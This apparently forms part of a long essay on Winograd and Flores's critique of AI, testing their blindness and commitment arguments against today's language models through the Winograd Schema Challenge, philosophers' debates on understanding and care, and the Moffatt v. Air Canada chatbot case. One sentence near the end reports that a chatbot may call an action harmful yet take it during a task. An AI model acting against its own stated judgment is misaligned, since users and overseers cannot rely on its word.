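The blindness argument has a gap between its second and third steps. The claim that nobody can fully state the background doesn't imply that a machine can't acquire it. People acquire theirs by taking part in a tradition, as Winograd and Flores themselves say, and a child learns how far to stand from a stranger without ever hearing a rule. The argument needs the further premise that a machine has only the distinctions somebody has explicitly put into it.

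Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT's AI laboratory, had complained of a similar leap in Dreyfus's early work. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a long and hostile essay, he accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could do the job because he could not imagine how one would work. The same objection applies to Dreyfus's apple example. It shows that a list of neutral traits is a poor description of how people see, but it doesn't settle whether some other mechanism could see as they do.

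Winograd and Flores tried to close the gap by considering programs that learn. The notes in *Creativity And Commitment* record their objections to three approaches.

The simplest kind of learning adjusts numbers. A checkers program might score a position by counting pieces, kings and so on, and learn from experience how much weight to give each count. Winograd and Flores objected that "a fixed structure is in place" and that learning only changes the weights within it. This is right about the checkers program, which can never take into account a feature of the board that its programmer left out.

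But the objection depends on what the weights apply to. Suppose a program adjusts millions of connections between tiny patches of light and dark until it can tell cats from dogs. Its structure is as fixed as the checkers program's, but nobody programmed in features such as ears or snouts. If it comes to respond to snouts, it learned that distinction from the pictures. The programmer's choices still constrain what it can learn, as the structure of a nervous system constrains what an animal can learn, but they no longer list the things it can tell apart.

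Another approach builds new concepts by combining old ones. "Steeple" was built this way, although a person supplied the combination, whereas a learning program would search for it. Winograd and Flores objected that the results contain only the ingredients the programmer chose. This objection is stronger than their objection to weights when the ingredients are already concepts, such as BLOCK and SUPPORT, but it weakens as the ingredients get smaller. For example, every English sentence is a combination of 26 letters and some punctuation, which does little to limit what people can write about.

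Winograd and Flores also considered artificial evolution, in which programs vary at random and the better ones survive. They objected that there are so many possible programs that no meaningful learning would happen in practice. This objection concerns time and computing power. It can't show that evolving a program that understands is impossible, since natural evolution did produce creatures with backgrounds after a very long search.

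The book's remarks on learning are good criticism of the learning programs of its day, but they don't establish that computers cannot understand language. In 1986 Winograd and Flores described a program as "forever limited" to the world its programmer had spelled out. Winograd later seems to have held a narrower view. In *Thinking machines* (1991), he traced the trouble to a philosophy of "patchwork rationalism" that had guided AI research, and he said explicitly that the details of silicon circuits or Boolean logic were not the cause. He argued that AI "as now conceived" was limited to one kind of intelligence, which he compared to bureaucracy.

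In a February 2000 interview with Vendelø, Winograd said explicitly that he believed thinking to be "purely a mechanical process". But he rejected the idea that when he thinks about a dog, something like a computer's symbol for "dog" becomes active in his brain. He saw no ultimate limit that would put some kind of intelligence permanently out of reach, but he thought that the basic science was missing, that it might be 10, 20 or 50 years away, and that it would come from biology.

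He also gave an example that counts against the missing premise. When he was a student, people argued heatedly about whether a computer would need full logical understanding to take dictation. Many words and phrases sound alike, and a human typist chooses between them by knowing what the speaker is talking about. By 2000, dictation programs were up to 90 percent accurate using statistics from large amounts of data, without any logical understanding. Nobody had written down the knowledge a typist uses, but the programs had learned enough of a substitute from examples to make most of the same choices.

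Winograd didn't regard taking dictation as understanding, and a program that can do it is still a long way from one that can ask a speaker what she meant. He expected processing power and statistics to produce more successes of this kind over the next twenty years, but he didn't expect any of them to feel like a machine thinking as a person does. Still, the people who had said that dictation required full understanding were wrong.

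### The reviews of 1987

In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book and a reply from Winograd and Flores. Some of the reviewers were close to the work the book attacked. Bobrow, who had built STUDENT and later built KRL with Winograd, wrote one review with Mark Stefik (Stefik and Bobrow, 1987). Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist whose research on how people act in particular situations had influenced Winograd and Flores, wrote another, and André Vellino wrote the third. William Clancey, who worked on expert systems at Stanford, wrote the fourth, which he had already issued as a report, *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition* (1986), subtitled "a favorable interpretation".

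According to notes on their reply, *On understanding computers and cognition*, Winograd and Flores welcomed Clancey's description of the book as opposed to illusion and not to technology. The description fits the passages on DOCTOR, and this opposition to illusion goes back to Winograd's warning about ELIZA in Tokyo. Opposing illusion is more modest than claiming that no computer can ever understand, since one can give up illusions about DOCTOR without deciding what some future machine might do.

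They also took the reviewers' differing readings of the book as support for their theory that readers with different backgrounds understand the same text differently. This is rather weak support, because reviewers disagree about most ambitious books, and someone who believes that sentences have fixed literal meanings can explain the disagreement by saying that some reviewers misread the book or that parts of it were unclear.

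Winograd and Flores granted that nobody could define the rationalistic tradition precisely, but thought it would be foolish to ignore its power for that reason. This is a reasonable answer about intellectual history. It is less useful to a researcher who has built a new kind of program and wants to know whether the blindness argument covers it, because that depends on where the tradition's boundaries lie.

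Their most important clarification was that the background is something people live in, made up of practices and a history of conversations, rather than a set of beliefs, desires and dispositions that someone could articulate. This strengthens the case against SHRDLU and KRL, which both depended on somebody writing knowledge down piece by piece, and explains why a longer list would not have fixed either of them. But it makes the missing premise harder to defend. If the background was never a list of statements, we should expect every attempt to list it to fail, and we can infer little from those failures about a machine that picks up practices from examples.

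## How far the claim holds for today's language models

Winograd wrote a dictionary entry for "cube" in SHRDLU, but a large language model has no such entry. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. To train it, developers give it the start of a passage, and it computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Then people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.

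Developers don't program a language model with a definition of a cube or rules for how city councils behave. If it uses such words properly, it has learned the distinctions from examples. The blindness argument depended on the premise that a machine has only the distinctions somebody explicitly put into it, which is false for language models. Their developers still choose the training text and which answers to reward, so the models can have blind spots, but nobody could find them by reading a list of programmed concepts.

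This doesn't settle whether the models understand language. A machine might converse about anything and still lack a background in the book's sense. Even with a background, it might be unable to make a commitment.

### Councilmen, raincoats and detective stories

As of late 2026, the leading models can converse on almost any subject. They also work as agents, taking many steps on a computer to reach a goal. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped solve famous open problems in mathematics. A reader of the 1986 book would not have expected any of this.

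In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made up of sentence pairs modeled on Winograd's example about the councilmen and the permit. The two sentences in a pair differ by a word or phrase that changes what a pronoun refers to. Grammar doesn't determine what the pronoun refers to, and Levesque wanted pairs that a program couldn't solve by checking which words often occur together. At a competition in 2016 the best program scored 58 percent, not far above guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on such sentences were scoring above 90 percent. Lemelin (2025) notes in *Haugeland's understanding* that Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had helped to run the challenge, now concede that language models have beaten it.

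Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun responded by asking whether the challenge had ever tested common sense. They may be right that it didn't, just as taking dictation turned out not to require full logical understanding. But Winograd had used the sentence as an example of what a program could not translate correctly without knowing about the world, and programs can now translate it correctly.

In a 1979 essay, the American philosopher John Haugeland set a harder standard, which Lemelin applies to current models. Haugeland began with chess, where anyone who doubts that a machine is really playing can check whether its moves make sense over a whole game. Ordinary language also takes common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader knows that "it" means the raincoat. Detective stories are harder still, because a reader has to guess where the plot is going in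 order to see which details matter.

Lemelin thinks today's models appear to meet all these demands. When asked about the raincoat, ChatGPT answered that a wet bathtub would give no clear reason for leaving a coat in it. This answer depends on a person's reasons for acting, which SHRDLU could hardly consider. Lemelin's judgment is more credible because he goes on to argue that the models don't understand language.

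Today's language models still invent facts and make strange mistakes in reasoning. In *Going Whole Hog*, a defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn against treating such failures as proof that a capacity is missing. Children also make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody concludes that they have no minds. The warning is reasonable, but some failures are stronger evidence of a missing capacity than others. DOCTOR's reply to the user who was swallowing poison was strong evidence because nothing in the program could have produced a better one.

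Winograd's warning of 1974, that a good response is evidence of understanding only if one knows how the program produced it, is harder to set aside. He could explain how SHRDLU produced "OK", but nobody can yet explain a language model's answers in comparable detail. Cappelen and Dever reject the demand, since people know that other people understand them without examining their brains. Their own argument starts from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and then adds what normally goes with that:

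- Whoever understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and so has beliefs.
- Answering is an action, and actions involve intentions and goals.

They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They support their starting point by citing the hundreds of millions of people who, after long use, think ChatGPT understands them. But some of ELIZA's users also thought it understood them, and they were wrong. The better evidence is that ChatGPT's answers usually hold up under follow-up questions, whereas a few odd sentences were enough to show that ELIZA did not understand.

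One can also accept that a chatbot's answers are meaningful without concluding that it understands them, just as a railway timetable has meaning without understanding anything. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's words have meaning whether or not it has mental states. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, also thinks the outputs are meaningful, but that it may make no sense to speak of the models as understanding.

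### Can a background come from text?

Winograd and Flores said that people acquire their background by growing up in a tradition. A language model learns about human traditions mostly from text, and philosophers disagree about how much it can learn about the world that way.

Cappelen and Dever think a language model's words can refer to things in the world. They rely on *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on links between the speaker and the world that the speaker may know nothing about. People today can talk about Plato, though they never met him, because the name reached them through a long chain of speakers. A model trained on human writing joins the same chains. Cappelen and Dever compare its contact with the world through text to "wearing gloves to get a better grip".

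The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a language model trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They imagine an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two English speakers and learns to predict their replies. It has never seen the things they discuss and could not pick them out. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answer that speakers can talk about things without being able to pick them out. For example, somebody who is wrong about everything the logician Gödel did can still use his name to talk about him.

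They also deny that a model is cut off from evidence, because being told something is one way of finding it out. In one of their examples, a user tells ChatGPT that a bag holds 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that the user has picked one at random. ChatGPT is 99.9 percent confident that the marble is red. When the user adds that the marble is small, ChatGPT's confidence that it is red drops to zero.

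All this bears on O'Malley's complaint that language must at some point refer to the world. It bears less directly on the background, because one can refer to Plato without knowing how to behave in ancient Athens. But writing records behaviour as well as facts, including how people ask favours, make excuses, and complain that somebody took them too literally. A model that has learned from enough of this can interpret a question about water in the refrigerator as a housemate would, without a rule about thirst. If having a background just means being able to interpret people in this way, language models have much of one.

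Lemelin thinks it means more. After chess, common sense and plot, Haugeland had named a further condition, that a reader must care about who he or she is. "The trouble with artificial intelligence", he wrote, "is that computers don't give a damn." Lemelin interprets this through Heidegger's idea of care, in which people find themselves in circumstances they didn't choose, get absorbed in what they are doing, and act with some view of who they might become. A biologist studying cell division tries to get the details right because her goals, self-respect and life with colleagues are involved. If the results don't hold up, she may have to question her methods and, in the extreme case, give up the framework on which she built her career.

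On this account, to have a world is to have things that matter and a way of life that can collapse. Lemelin holds that language models have neither, so they don't even read the texts they process. He also denies that adding care to a model's skills would produce a person. He thinks care changes what the other abilities are, so human and machine interpretation are different capacities even when they produce the same sentences. He would therefore not accept the usual reply that people and models do the same thing by different means, as birds and aeroplanes both fly.

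Nothing a model does could count against Lemelin's conclusion, and Lemelin sees no sign of a principled limit on what models can produce. The blindness argument could be tested, because it predicted that programs would fail when something unforeseen came up. Lemelin's argument predicts no particular failure in conversation, so its force depends on accepting Heidegger's account of understanding. Many researchers use the word differently. In their review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues write that language models "appear to possess some understanding of language", treating understanding as a matter of degree.

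Cappelen and Dever would dispute the premise that nothing matters to a model. They say ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and that training it on misinformation would thwart this want and make its "life" go less well. The want came from training, but parents instil wants in children too. When they asked the chatbot Claude what else it wanted, it listed five more things, including to understand and to correct its mistakes. The list is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing could produce it whether or not it wanted anything. Even a real goal can fall short of care in Haugeland's sense. ChatGPT can choose to play a chess position to win or to lose, and play accordingly, but it doesn't have to live with the result. Cappelen and Dever say they are far less sure of these arguments than of the claim that ChatGPT understands their questions.

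### Who answers for a chatbot's words

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

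Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

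The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, meaning here that the airline had carelessly given false information and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers did not find that anyone had broken a promise. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model, but the reasoning didn't depend on the technology. The people and organisation behind the chatbot had to answer for its words, which fits what Winograd and Flores said about computers in 1986.

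Rousse (2025), a philosopher who draws on Winograd and Flores, gives an everyday example in *Care at the Edge of Automation*. When a ride-sharing app shows that a driver is on the way, the passenger can rely on the message because a driver has agreed to come. Rousse concludes that "a promise is not a piece of information". Like The Coordinator, the app passes on a person's commitment, but a chatbot can compose a new statement that no person has seen or approved.

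*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) asks whether such a statement could be the chatbot's own assertion. Butlin and Viebahn require that the system's outputs have the function of describing how things are, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have further trained to be correct may meet the first but still fails the second. People can use such a model to make their own assertions, and then the sanctions fall on them.

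Users' complaints can lead a developer to retrain a chatbot, but retraining corrects the system as a repair corrects a clock. To count as a sanction, it would presumably have to be bad for the model, and Butlin and Viebahn think nothing is good or bad for language models. Cappelen and Dever disagree, because they think a model's goals can be thwarted. The dispute about commitment therefore depends partly on the dispute about care.

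Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects to the idea that owners can stand in for their chatbots. The commitments people take on in speech belong to the particular speaker. If a colleague says that the meeting has moved and the new room turns out to be empty, that colleague owes an explanation. A chatbot's owner can pay damages but didn't take part in the conversation. Löhr therefore thinks that either chatbots don't really speak, or people need to broaden their notion of responsibility to cover them.

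In slides for a keynote lecture, the computational linguist Schlangen (2025) set out an argument that language models don't assert anything, because assertion requires personhood and they aren't persons. Someone who is sure that language models do assert things can agree that assertion requires personhood and conclude that the models are persons. *Chatting with Bots* takes a middle position, classing chatbots as "proto-assertors" whose statements fall short of full assertion.

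Commitment also involves acting on what one has said. A chatbot may call an action harmful when a user asks about it, but still take that action while working on a task. People also act against their stated judgments, but others can then hold them to what they said.

The book's claim that a computer can *never* enter into a commitment is still too strong. Air Canada isn't a human being, but it makes a commitment every time it sells a ticket. It can do so because the law lets people sue it and it has money to lose. A legislature could give some AI systems a similar standing, with their own assets and a duty to pay for harm. Winograd and Flores could answer that people would still run the system and bear the losses, as they do in an airline. That is true of existing companies, but it doesn't rule out other arrangements.

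### Winograd on care

In a profile published by The Almanac, a local newspaper in California, Winograd calls AI "tremendously useful in an operational sense". He advises keeping it out of cases "where human care is really what matters".

Winograd centred his argument on care in *Machines of Caring Grace*, his 2024 reply to Morozov. He quoted Haugeland's remark that computers don't give a damn, and said it was as true of systems built on language models as of the older programs Haugeland had in mind. He called care "an underlying foundation of human meaning", not a kind of intelligence. In a lecture at Berkeley in spring 2025, *What Computers Can (and Still Can't) Do*, he revisited the 1986 book in light of language models. According to the design consultancy Sendfull, he quoted Haugeland there too.

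That October he spoke at the Topos Institute, a research organisation where Rousse works. His slides, Winograd (2025), *What's up with AI*, list ten candidates for the difference between humans and computers, including consciousness, intelligence, understanding and meaning. The next slide repeats the list and adds "Care". Another slide quotes a parent's account of Grem, a cuddly toy with a chatbot inside. When four-year-old Emma told Grem that she loved it, the toy replied that it loved her too. She later told her mother that Grem would always be there for her. A person who says this to a child takes on a very large commitment, but in this case nobody had taken it on, and Emma couldn't tell.

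Winograd's recent case replaces part of the 1986 claim and keeps another part. It doesn't need the blindness argument, which was about programs whose concepts somebody had written down. It keeps the commitment argument, with a reason the book left less explicit, that a machine can't be bound by its word if keeping it doesn't matter to the machine. But the claim is now about the machines that exist. Haugeland wrote that machines lack personality "at present", and Winograd himself said in 2000 that he saw no ultimate limit on machine intelligence. His practical question has also changed from whether computers understand language to what people should let them do.

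Care doesn't divide people from computers as neatly as the slides suggest, because keeping a human in a job ensures care only if the job lets them act on it. Winograd's own example of an uncaring system is a bureaucracy, in which an official says that he understands your concern but the rules are the rules. The official presumably cares about many things, but the organisation has arranged his job so that his care makes no difference. Air Canada's staff could read Moffatt's emails and the death certificate, but Moffatt still had to go to a tribunal.

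Winograd also has doubts about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. In his slides, he calls it a "naïve assumption" that there are general human values that people can articulate. He worries that people will write down what matters once and for all and then have machines optimize for what they wrote. He prefers to build guardrails incrementally against particular kinds of response.

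This is the book's argument about the background, applied to values, and there is a similar reply to it. Developers who train a model on human feedback don't need a complete statement of what people value. They can ask people which of two answers is better, and people can often tell without being able to explain why. But the training still turns those judgments into a score for the model to maximize, so the worry about optimization remains. Somebody also has to choose whose judgments to collect, and the model may learn its values from too few kinds of people. In his reply to Morozov, Winograd drew on the anthropologist Arturo Escobar's argument that conventional technology design favours a single global outlook centred on efficiency and growth, and he traced the problem to the way developers collect data, train networks and put models to use.
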